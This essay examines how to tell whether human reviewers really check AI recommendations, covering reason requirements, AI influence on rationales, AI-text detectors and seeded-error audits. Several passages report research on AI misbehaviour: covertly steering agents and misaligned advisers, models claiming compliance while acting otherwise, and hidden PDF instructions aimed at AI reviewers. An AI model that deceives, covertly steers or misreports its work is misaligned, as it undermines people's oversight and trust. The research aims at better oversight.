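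Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and many will do extra work for an applicant they believe the AI has wronged. But in the model, an office can make matters worse by demanding better reasons only for overrides, because this increases c. The model also suggests that the burden is small if staff can get past the box by typing meaningless letters, as some hospital staff did to dismiss medication alerts. Reviewers may also be less likely to open the file when overriding takes more work than agreeing, because finding a problem would give them more to do.

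The UK Home Office has used a tool that identifies and prioritises immigration cases and recommends people for enforcement action, such as removal from the country. According to training material obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials had to explain in writing when they rejected certain recommendations but could accept them with a click. The group feared that officials would rubber-stamp the tool's output.

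From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Critics attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and belief in the computer's objectivity, so the figure can't show how much a reason requirement suppresses overrides. Like any low override rate, it also can't show that the clerks were wrong to agree with the software.

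A better test would randomly assign reviewers to give reasons for every decision, only for overrides, or not at all, and then compare how many known errors each group caught. Tao and colleagues tested only two of these arrangements. Their students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections, so the result doesn't support the common practice of requiring reasons only from reviewers who disagree with the AI.

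Requiring a reason for every decision would remove the asymmetry but produce a lot of routine text. An office could instead select cases at random and, before the reviewer decides each one, tell her that she must give a reason whatever she concludes. Approving and overriding would then take the same effort, and she would write far fewer reasons. It is an open question whether she would also examine the unselected cases more carefully.

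### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to make reviewers think is to have them judge the case before seeing the AI's recommendation. This is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick, automatic decisions. Judging first is meant to produce independent judgement, while requiring a written reason is meant mainly to get reviewers to engage.

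*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals. Reviewers have to complete their own evaluation before they can open the AI's. The tool then displays the two side by side and highlights the differences. The paper demonstrates the tool on a single research paper and doesn't test whether this order improves decisions.

Tao and colleagues cite earlier research in which other forcing functions, such as delaying the AI's suggestion or making people ask for it, made people adopt suggestions more critically. But *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that found no benefit from forming a view first. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers reduced from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally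 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

One group of physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Overall they did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the final stage they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%. With so few physicians, a gap of that size in one stage may be partly due to chance. We also can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the physicians abandoned correct first answers, which would be deferring to the AI, or were wrong from the start, which would mean they needed training or better evidence.

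Only 12.5% of the physicians reported without prompting that the AI had deteriorated, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly. Yet if the AI was wrong every time in the final stage, each correct answer in that stage was an override, so physicians must have departed from the AI's answer in more than half of those cases. Physicians seem able to disagree with individual outputs without recognising that the system has failed.

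The trial has clear limits. It tested only one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems in practice. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. Neely still doubts that a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

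The physicians' and students' results are compatible because the two experiments tested different requirements on different tasks. A student could often detect a flawed suggestion by comparing it with the draft, and writing a reason may have prompted that comparison. Answering first won't help a physician who can't hear the difference between two heart sounds. The benefits office has cases of both sorts. A reviewer can compare the date in the AI's summary with the landlord's letter, but she may have no way to check the AI's estimate that an applicant is likely to commit fraud.

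Having reviewers form a view first provides useful evidence, whether or not it improves their decisions. If the form saves a reviewer's first answer and her reason before it displays the AI's output, she can't have taken either from that output. The office can also see when she changed her mind and which way. She could still enter "approve" and "consistent with policy" every time and then adopt the AI's answer. But if her first answer never varied and her final answer always matched the AI's, that would be much harder to explain than forty approvals in a row.

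## What if the reviewer's reason comes from the AI?

Most review forms show the reviewer the AI's recommendation and explanation before she writes anything, so her reason may come straight from the AI. Suppose the AI in the benefits office recommends refusing a claim for help with rent and explains, "The tenancy ended on 3 March, before the claim period began." The reviewer agrees and writes, "Tenancy ended 3 March, before the claim period."

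The reviewer could have arrived at the same eight words in any of three ways. She may have opened the landlord's letter, checked the date and adopted the AI's argument because it was right. She may have repeated the argument without opening the letter, or asked a chatbot to write a rationale and pasted in the result.

| Where the rationale came from | Was the review engaged? | Was the judgement independent? |
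|---|---|---|
| She weighed the AI's argument and adopted it | Yes | No |
| She repeated the AI's argument without weighing it | No | No |
| She had an AI write the rationale | Depends on what she did beforehand | Depends on what she did beforehand |

A reviewer who weighs the AI's argument and then adopts it should be enough if the office only wants someone to catch the AI's mistakes, because she would have noticed if the letter had given a different date. She isn't enough if the office wants a second opinion.

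### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

The best evidence on how AI arguments end up in people's written reasons is a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reports it in full. Fifty professional analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

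All of the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four choices on which experts can reasonably disagree. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
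| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time | Compare levels and adjust for differences between farms |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the programme | The cooperative's whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for its side, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts knew about this or guessed it.

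On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival (86 − 14).

Unlike an ordinary approval rate, this figure can't be explained by the accuracy of the AI's advice, because the agent had no better reason to favour its side than the other.

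Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts only limited protection. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

### What the analysts wrote afterwards

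When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, in some cases almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 77% is the share of analysts who reused at least one of the agent's arguments in at least one answer, so an analyst who did this once counts the same as one who did it throughout. Unlike the 86%, it also has no obvious chance level. There are a limited number of good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and an analyst who had preferred that measure for years might well give the same one as the agent. Working out how much of the 77% came from the agent would require knowing how often analysts give these arguments when no agent has suggested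 them.

The 15% is poor evidence that the analysts who left the agent out were hiding anything. People asked why they chose a measure will naturally talk about the measure, and they rarely credit the colleague who first made a point to them. But an auditor who read only the analysts' explanations would usually not have known that an AI was involved. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

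### Persuaded, or just going along?

Herdagdelen and colleagues write that the agent's priors settled most of the analysis, whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". They don't claim that the analysts were careless. The trial can't distinguish the two explanations, because an analyst who found the agent's argument convincing would have picked the same option as one who wanted to get the job finished, and both could have given the same reason.

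Some details of the sessions suggest that the analysts were going along with the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its view first, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no view of their own by then. The agent also rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. But an analyst's silence doesn't prove a lack of thought, since an analyst can consider an argument and accept it without typing anything.

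The usual way to test whether reviewers weigh an agent's arguments or just go along with the agent is to seed errors, but that wouldn't have worked here because neither option was an error. One could instead vary the quality of the agent's arguments. Reviewers who weigh the arguments should follow strong ones more often than weak ones, while reviewers who just go along should follow both about equally often.

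The clearest sign that an analyst went along with the agent would be a recommendation that contradicted the analyst's own numbers. The researchers planned to test for this, and estimated that the agent's lean made such recommendations 23 percentage points more common, but with p = 0.110 the difference could easily be chance.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was also uncertain. A recommendation was 17 points more likely when the agent favoured it, but this was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). The agent could still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. Each could move the estimate by several points, and the cooperative's board wanted the programme only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to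 expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who takes the final decision herself may have little left to decide if the AI has already chosen which documents to summarise and which rule to apply.

### How far to trust the trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration should come before the first participant starts, because it is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. The delay probably matters little for the main finding, because an effect of 72 points would appear under almost any reasonable analysis.

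The artificial setting is a bigger limitation. The study used one task with synthetic data, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent also had explicit instructions to take sides.

But an agent without such orders isn't neutral. When the researchers ran one, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家, they warned that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. If ten reviewers in the benefits office give the same reason, they appear to have reached it independently, but they may all have read the same AI explanation.

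Eleven other analysts did the task without the agent. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of their analyses (only six of the eleven), compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) also reports that the eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. I wouldn't call this comparison a second experiment, but it does suggest that working without the agent leads to more flaws and takes longer.

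 An organisation that kept its analysts away from the agent to protect their independence might get slower and worse work.

### Do explanations help reviewers or win them over?

An AI's explanation should in principle help a reviewer find the AI's mistakes, because it gives her something to check. But it may also just make the recommendation more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues compared these possibilities in an experiment at Harvard Business School, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written explanations.

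Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended than those who worked alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Judged against in-depth expert evaluations, they also screened better than people working alone, whether or not the AI explained its recommendations. Evaluators who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often than those who saw only recommendations, but were no more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the explanations helped people check the recommendations.

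Explanations don't always have this effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced blind acceptance only when they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources led people to rely more on the correct ones. A link to the landlord's letter would probably help the benefits reviewer more than a well-written paragraph about it.

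People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so arguing with it is pointless. If reviewers feel the same way, few of them will write down objections, and the lack of objections in their rationales will be weak evidence of the quality of the AI's argument.

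In the Anthropic trial, following the agent did no obvious harm because both options were defensible. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, in which the choices had a better and a worse answer. In it, 233 people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some of the advisers secretly aimed to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. Yet in the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful. A reviewer's sincere statement that the AI's explanation was useful is therefore not much evidence that she tested it.

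### Measuring AI overlap

An office can measure AI overlap in wording or in arguments, and the two measures can give opposite results. The rationale "Tenancy ended 3 March, before the claim period" contains six three-word sequences, and four of them appear in the AI's explanation, so the overlap in wording is 0.67. If the reviewer had written "She had left the flat before the months she is claiming for", the overlap in wording would be 0. The overlap in arguments is 1 in both cases, because each rationale makes a single argument, which the AI also made.

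Counting arguments comes closer to measuring what the office wants to know, but a person or a language model has to decide when two arguments are the same. It is also unfair to reviewers in simple cases. If the end of the tenancy settles the matter, a reviewer who never saw the AI's explanation would give the same reason.

Welzel and Vincent show how to allow for this. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline with key points for the creative task. The researchers then compared each text with the AI's suggestion for that task in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment, including texts whose writers had never seen the suggestion. Those texts gave them a baseline for how similar two texts on the same question are anyway.

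People who had seen the complete answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. Each format went with a different task, so the study can't show whether a complete answer influences people more than an outline does. The suggestions also contained no errors, so it can't show whether the people who reused the most had checked the least.

An office could build the same baseline by hiding the AI's explanation in a random sample of cases. Suppose reviewers' reasons share 15% of their three-word runs with explanations they haven't seen and 40% with explanations they have. The 25-point difference would be the AI's influence on their wording. To measure its influence on their arguments, the office could use a coin flip, as the Anthropic trial did. When two grounds for refusal both apply, the software could show one of them at random. If reviewers mostly write down the ground they saw, their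 reasons aren't independent of the AI, although they may still have checked that the ground applies.

Welzel and Vincent also built a writing interface that shows the writer, as she types, how closely her text follows the AI's response. Four students tried it, thinking aloud while they wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing. Four people are far too few to show that it changes behaviour. A benefits reviewer who saw a high score might go back to the file, or she might swap a few words until the score fell.

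### When an AI writes the whole rationale

The reviewer might not write any of her reason herself. Telling reviewers not to use AI only partly prevents this. Welzel and Vincent told all 54 of their participants not to use outside tools, then excluded 7 who did.

The best evidence on whether software can recognise such text comes from peer review. Some scientific conferences forbid reviewers to use language models, while others let them use one to polish a review they wrote themselves. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can enforce a polishing-only rule. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released, and had language models write new reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human help. The full collection has 50,156 reviews.

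At one extreme, the model received only the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. This imitates a reviewer who contributes no opinion of her own. In a middle group, the model expanded key points from a human review, turning an average of 163 words into 679. At the other extreme, it received a complete human review and edited only the grammar, flow and clarity.

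The table gives results for two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and for Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the three free ones. Free detectors like it measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

| Detector | Fully AI-written reviews identified | AI-polished human reviews labelled "AI" | Unaided human reviews labelled "AI" |
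|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 3.4% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors are very good at identifying reviews written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Their measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the old human reviews are public and could have been in their training data. They are weaker on the polished reviews and labelled about 3% of them as AI-written, even though each detector also has a "mixed" label. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 false accusations. Translation by a language model caused similar errors, so reviewers who write in a second language would be at particular risk of being falsely accused.

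Pangram still labelled 92.8% of the simplest AI-written reviews "AI" or "mixed" after they were paraphrased to evade detection, and GPTZero labelled 86.7% that way. Disguising a polished human review made it more likely to be labelled "AI".

These results are for reviews of about 350 words. A rationale of a dozen words gives a detector far less evidence, and a person and a chatbot may both write "Tenancy ended 3 March, before the claim period". An office would need to test a detector on its own short texts before relying on its results.

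According to Saha and colleagues, ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, hid white text in the papers' PDFs instructing any AI model that read them to put a covert watermark in its review. The organisers could then look for the watermark. This avoids guessing from style whether AI wrote a review, but it catches only reviewers who give the whole document to a chatbot and don't notice the watermark. To use this method, a benefits office would also have to hide text in applicants' files, which seems hard to defend.

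### Comparing ideas with what an AI would have written

A detector could also compare the reviewer's reason with what AIs write about the same case. Conference organisers, for example, can ask several language models to review a paper and measure how closely a submitted review resembles theirs. In an office, the AI's explanation already exists, and generating a few more with popular chatbots would cost very little.

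Saha and colleagues found that this method works for groups of reviews but not for single ones. On average, similarity to the AI reviews differed between the levels of AI help, but the scores overlapped so much that they couldn't separate many polished human reviews from fully AI-written ones. An office might use the method to estimate whether AI-written rationales are becoming more common in a department, without accusing any individual. Detectors trained on peer reviews didn't solve the problem either, because they failed on text from language models that weren't in their training data.

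Polishing a review with AI changes its wording but should leave its ideas alone, so comparing ideas should in principle distinguish AI-polished reviews from AI-written ones better than comparing wording does. Sem-Detect, a May 2026 detector for peer reviews, takes this approach. If a reviewer raises objections that language models rarely raise about the paper, she probably thought of them herself, even if the prose is polished.

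The same reasoning works less well for benefits decisions. A research paper has dozens of possible weaknesses, and two experts often choose different ones. A rent claim may depend on one date, which every competent reviewer and model will mention. A common idea is therefore hardly any evidence that the reviewer contributed nothing, though an unusual one is good evidence that she contributed something.

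### What fluent AI text does to the other tests

When a chatbot writes a new reason for each case, the wording changes with the case, so most of the measures that would catch forty identical entries won't catch these reasons. They also score well on specificity and evidence, and can include an opposing point if the prompt asks for one.

Comparing the reviewer's reason with the output of the office's own AI may not catch an explanation pasted from a different chatbot, although provenance data would still record the paste. If the reviewer uploads the whole file, the chatbot's explanation may even include a conflict between the applicant's form and the landlord's letter that the office's AI left out. Such a detail is therefore good evidence that a person looked at the file, but only where reviewers can't give the file to another AI.

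Proof that an AI wrote the reason would not prove that the review was perfunctory. The reviewer may have read the file for ten minutes, made up her mind, and then asked a chatbot to turn four rough notes into a paragraph. Saha and colleagues cite usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to modify text the user supplied.

But polishing is also risky, because the model may add new points instead of only improving the language. Saha and colleagues found that this can happen when people upload the paper along with their draft or don't tell the model to preserve the content. A benefits reviewer who did this could sign a rationale that honestly described what she checked, except for a sentence about a bank statement she had never opened. An office that permits AI for wording could reduce the risk by keeping her rough notes with the finished text. An auditor would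 learn more from "Letter says 3 March, form says April, doesn't matter, claim starts June" than from the paragraph a chatbot made of it.

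## How could a detector be tested, and what could go wrong in using it?

To find out how often a detector is right, an office needs a measure of engagement that doesn't come from the rationales. Checking the detector against experienced staff who read the same rationales wouldn't be enough, because a fluent paragraph pasted from a chatbot could fool both.

### Readers who had only the text

A May 2026 experiment on AI systems, not human reviewers, shows how badly readers can do without outside evidence. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI models how to do a task, for example by opening each of fifty files individually. Most models agreed, but without further emphasis on the instruction, none of the six followed it in any of 60 sessions. Logs of the software tools they used showed, for example, a model processing all the files in a single batch after promising to read them one by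 one.

Ten people without special expertise then tried to tell real from false compliance in 29 matched pairs of sessions, using only the text. Shin excluded one who had seen the tool logs. The other nine hardly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance), and their majority vote identified none of the 15 items in which the model had really complied. Language models that judged the same text averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A program that scored the logs was at least 95% accurate.

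Readers who distrusted every session would also have identified none of the 15, so the low agreement is better evidence that the text contained little useful information. Shin goes further and argues that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect this gap from text alone. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing a text can't extract information about behaviour that the text doesn't contain. But the theorem doesn't establish how much information the text does contain. Someone has to measure this for human reviewers, which requires an equivalent of the tool log.

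### Four outside measures

| Measure | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Whether the reviewer catches a mistake when there is one | Staff have to create realistic errors and intercept those she misses |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether she could have examined the file | Little money, but close monitoring of staff |
| Repeat review by a second person | Whether someone else reaches the same decision | A second full review of every sampled case |
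| Deliberately degraded AI advice | Whether she notices that the system has become worse | Safe only on closed or simulated cases |

An office that seeds errors also has to count how often each reviewer rejects correct recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. It calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced reviewers.

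A missed error can also reflect a lack of skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. The difficulty of the defect mattered even more, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. An office that gave one reviewer easy errors and another hard ones would therefore learn very little about either reviewer.

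The same experiment gives some support for measuring time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking. They also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Software that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention would therefore have been more likely to flag the tasks where they succeeded. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure. Asking participants how sure they were didn't help either, because they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks they failed.

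A log of opened documents is most useful for showing that a reviewer didn't check something. If a rent claim depends on the landlord's letter and the reviewer never opened it, she can't have checked the date in it, unless the letter also appeared elsewhere on her screen. A record that she opened the letter doesn't show that she read it.

Repeat review uses real cases and needs no deception, but it takes a lot of time to find missed errors. If a second person reviews 500 files at twelve minutes each, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the earlier decision, the work takes 100 hours. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, those files contain only about ten errors. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, because two careful people can decide a difficult case differently, and the second reviewer may be the careless one.

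An office could produce errors much faster by lowering the AI's accuracy in a simulation. At 60% accuracy, forty files would contain about 16 errors. The researchers did roughly this with the physicians who classified heart sounds. But the result would describe how people behave when the AI fails often, and most reviewers work with an AI that fails rarely.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

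Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The security officer (screener) presses a button if she suspects a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the added image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that under EU rules, many airports send screeners with low scores for retraining and let them return only after they pass a test.

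In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projections per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a score has consequences for an individual, the researchers strongly recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average, and ideally more than 0.9, which took about 480.

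Reliability fell over the four years because screeners improved, or because they learned to recognise the images. When almost all screeners catch almost every image, their scores can't distinguish between them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem in cabin baggage. The hit rates of 333 screeners on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, even with seven months of data. With harder images of hold baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. A benefits office that seeded only absurd errors, such as a housing payment of ten million pounds, would get scores as uninformative as those from the cabin bags.

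The scores help predict whether screeners will catch real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher. However, screeners caught projected threats more often than real items, so a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener will stop 90% of real threats.

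One reason may be that many projections look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners considered 34% of the images physically odd or implausible. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for threats projected onto bags. An office could avoid much of this by planting mistakes that its AI has actually made. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases and stop looking for real errors.

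The hit rate also does not measure false alarms. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin baggage study, individual screeners raised alarms on an estimated 0% to 19% of bags without a projected threat. Some of these alarms will have been justified, since a bag can contain a real prohibited item.

Planting threats also changes the behaviour being measured, and airports use projection partly so that screeners see threats more often. If 2% of an office's AI recommendations are wrong and the office seeds errors into another 3%, reviewers will meet more than twice as many errors as before. They may well become more careful, which is good for applicants, but the catch rate will then overstate how well they would perform without the test.

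The United States had trouble collecting the data. Grover (2016) told the Senate in *Aviation Security* that some airports had failed to report screeners' test results between 2009 and 2014. GAO, the federal audit office where Grover worked, attributed the gaps in projection data to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. Grover also said that one of the security agency's own covert testing programmes probably overstated performance, because an independent contractor got different results. Good Morning America reported that in another set of undercover tests, screeners failed to stop weapons or explosives 95% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with projection scores, because the tests covered the whole checkpoint and not just the X-ray images, but it is a good reason to have outsiders run some of the tests.

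Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose similar tests for the people who oversee AI agents inside AI companies. They note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Researchers have planted failures to test the companies' automatic monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch failures, because people act differently when they suspect a test.

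### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors. Her observed catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If a colleague catches 16 of the 20, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The airport results allow a rough estimate of how little 20 errors reveal. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has the reliability

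kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula closely matched the real data in Buser and colleagues' study. Under this formula, if 100 errors give a reliability of 0.7, 20 errors give only 0.32. About two thirds of the variation between reviewers' scores would then be due to chance. The exact figure would differ in a benefits office, because it depends on how much the reviewers really differ.

A reviewer who decides forty files a day, 3% of which contain seeded errors, sees 1.2 seeded errors a day. She would need about 17 working days to see 20 of them, 83 to see 100, and 178, most of a year, to see the 214 that the airport needed for a reliability of 0.8.

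Sample size matters for overrides too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". If the error rate is 2%, this is too harsh over forty files, since even a perfect reviewer may well see no errors. It is much more reasonable over 300 files, where the chance of seeing none is only about 0.2%.

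### How many flags would be right?

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false flags if perfunctory reviews are uncommon. Suppose 10% of 10,000 rationales come from perfunctory reviews, and the detector catches 70% of these with a false positive rate of 10%. It correctly flags 700 of the 1,000 perfunctory reviews and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 engaged ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged reviews that were perfunctory, is 700 out of 1,600, or 44%.

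| Share of reviews that are perfunctory | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 140 | 980 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 700 | 900 | 44% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 700 | 75% |

The detector is the same in every row. A vendor who tested it on a collection in which half the rationales were perfunctory could truthfully report a precision of 87.5%, but in an office where 2% were perfunctory, seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

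### Pooling by team or by month

Pooling results gives a more precise estimate, but only of an average across reviewers or months. If each of ten reviewers sees 20 seeded errors and the team catches 120 of the 200, the interval around 60% narrows to between 53% and 67%. The office can then say that the team misses at least a third of such errors, and it might reduce the team's workload or change the form. It still can't tell which reviewers are responsible. Pooling one reviewer's results over ten months gives the same interval for her alone, but averaging her good and bad months could hide an improvement halfway through.

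Flags can be pooled as well. With the detector described above, if p is the share of perfunctory reviews in a team, the share of its rationales that the detector flags should be

f = 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = (f − 0.1)/0.6. A team with 16% of its rationales flagged would have about 10% perfunctory reviews, and a team with 28% flagged would have about 30%. The office can estimate this reasonably well even though it can't trust any single flag.

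However, the formula assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often in both teams. Suppose the second team handles simple renewals, and its careful reviewers repeat themselves so much that its false positive rate is 25%. Then, with 28% of its reviews flagged, only about 7% are perfunctory, which is lower than the first team's share and reverses the ranking.

The same problem affects monthly totals for individuals. False flags don't fall at random, because a careful reviewer who writes tersely does so every day. If they did, a reviewer who writes 800 rationales a month and is always engaged should get about 80 false flags, and a total of 240 would clearly suggest perfunctory review. But a careful, terse reviewer could reach 240 because of her style. More data will remove chance from her score but not the detector's bias against her style, so the office will become more confident in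 a wrong conclusion.

### Once reviewers know the text is scored

Reviewers will adapt to whatever the software measures. They can pad their rationales or vary the wording without opening the file, and a chatbot can do both for them in a few seconds. Accuracy measured before reviewers knew about the detector may therefore not hold afterwards.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people change their writing in response to a warning. Some writers saw a notice about AI detection and others didn't. Judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The effect is small, but a single notice produced it. A reviewer whose job depends on her score has a stronger motive to change her writing and can practise every day.

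Filtering people by their written reasons can work to some extent before they adapt. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), online workers labelled examples and briefly explained each label. The researchers rejected 1,163 of 2,363 answers, mainly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied. The rejected answers were evidently also hastier. They took about one minute and 40 seconds on average, calculated from the averages for approved answers (three minutes) and all answers (two minutes and 20 seconds). The researchers had disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut to make it harder to use AI, but a worker could still have retyped a chatbot's answer.

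Seeded errors are harder to game than written reasons, because the most reliable way to catch them is to check the files. Reviewers could still override more often to be safe, which the office can detect by counting the correct recommendations they reject. They could also tell each other which cases are planted, which the office can limit by using each planted case only once.

### Who gets the false flags

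An overall false positive rate of 10% may hide large differences between groups. If the rate is 5% for four fifths of reviewers and 30% for the rest, the average is still 10%. An engaged reviewer in the smaller group who writes 800 rationales a month would get 240 false flags.

People who write in a second language could easily be in that group. Naito cites a test in which widely used AI-text detectors misclassified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Tests for text reuse may also wrongly flag these writers, because someone unsure of her English has good reason to reuse a sentence she knows is correct. Staff with routine cases are also at risk, as the team with simple renewals shows. Before using a detector, an office should measure its false positive rate separately for each of these groups, and for people who dictate their rationales or use assistive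 software.

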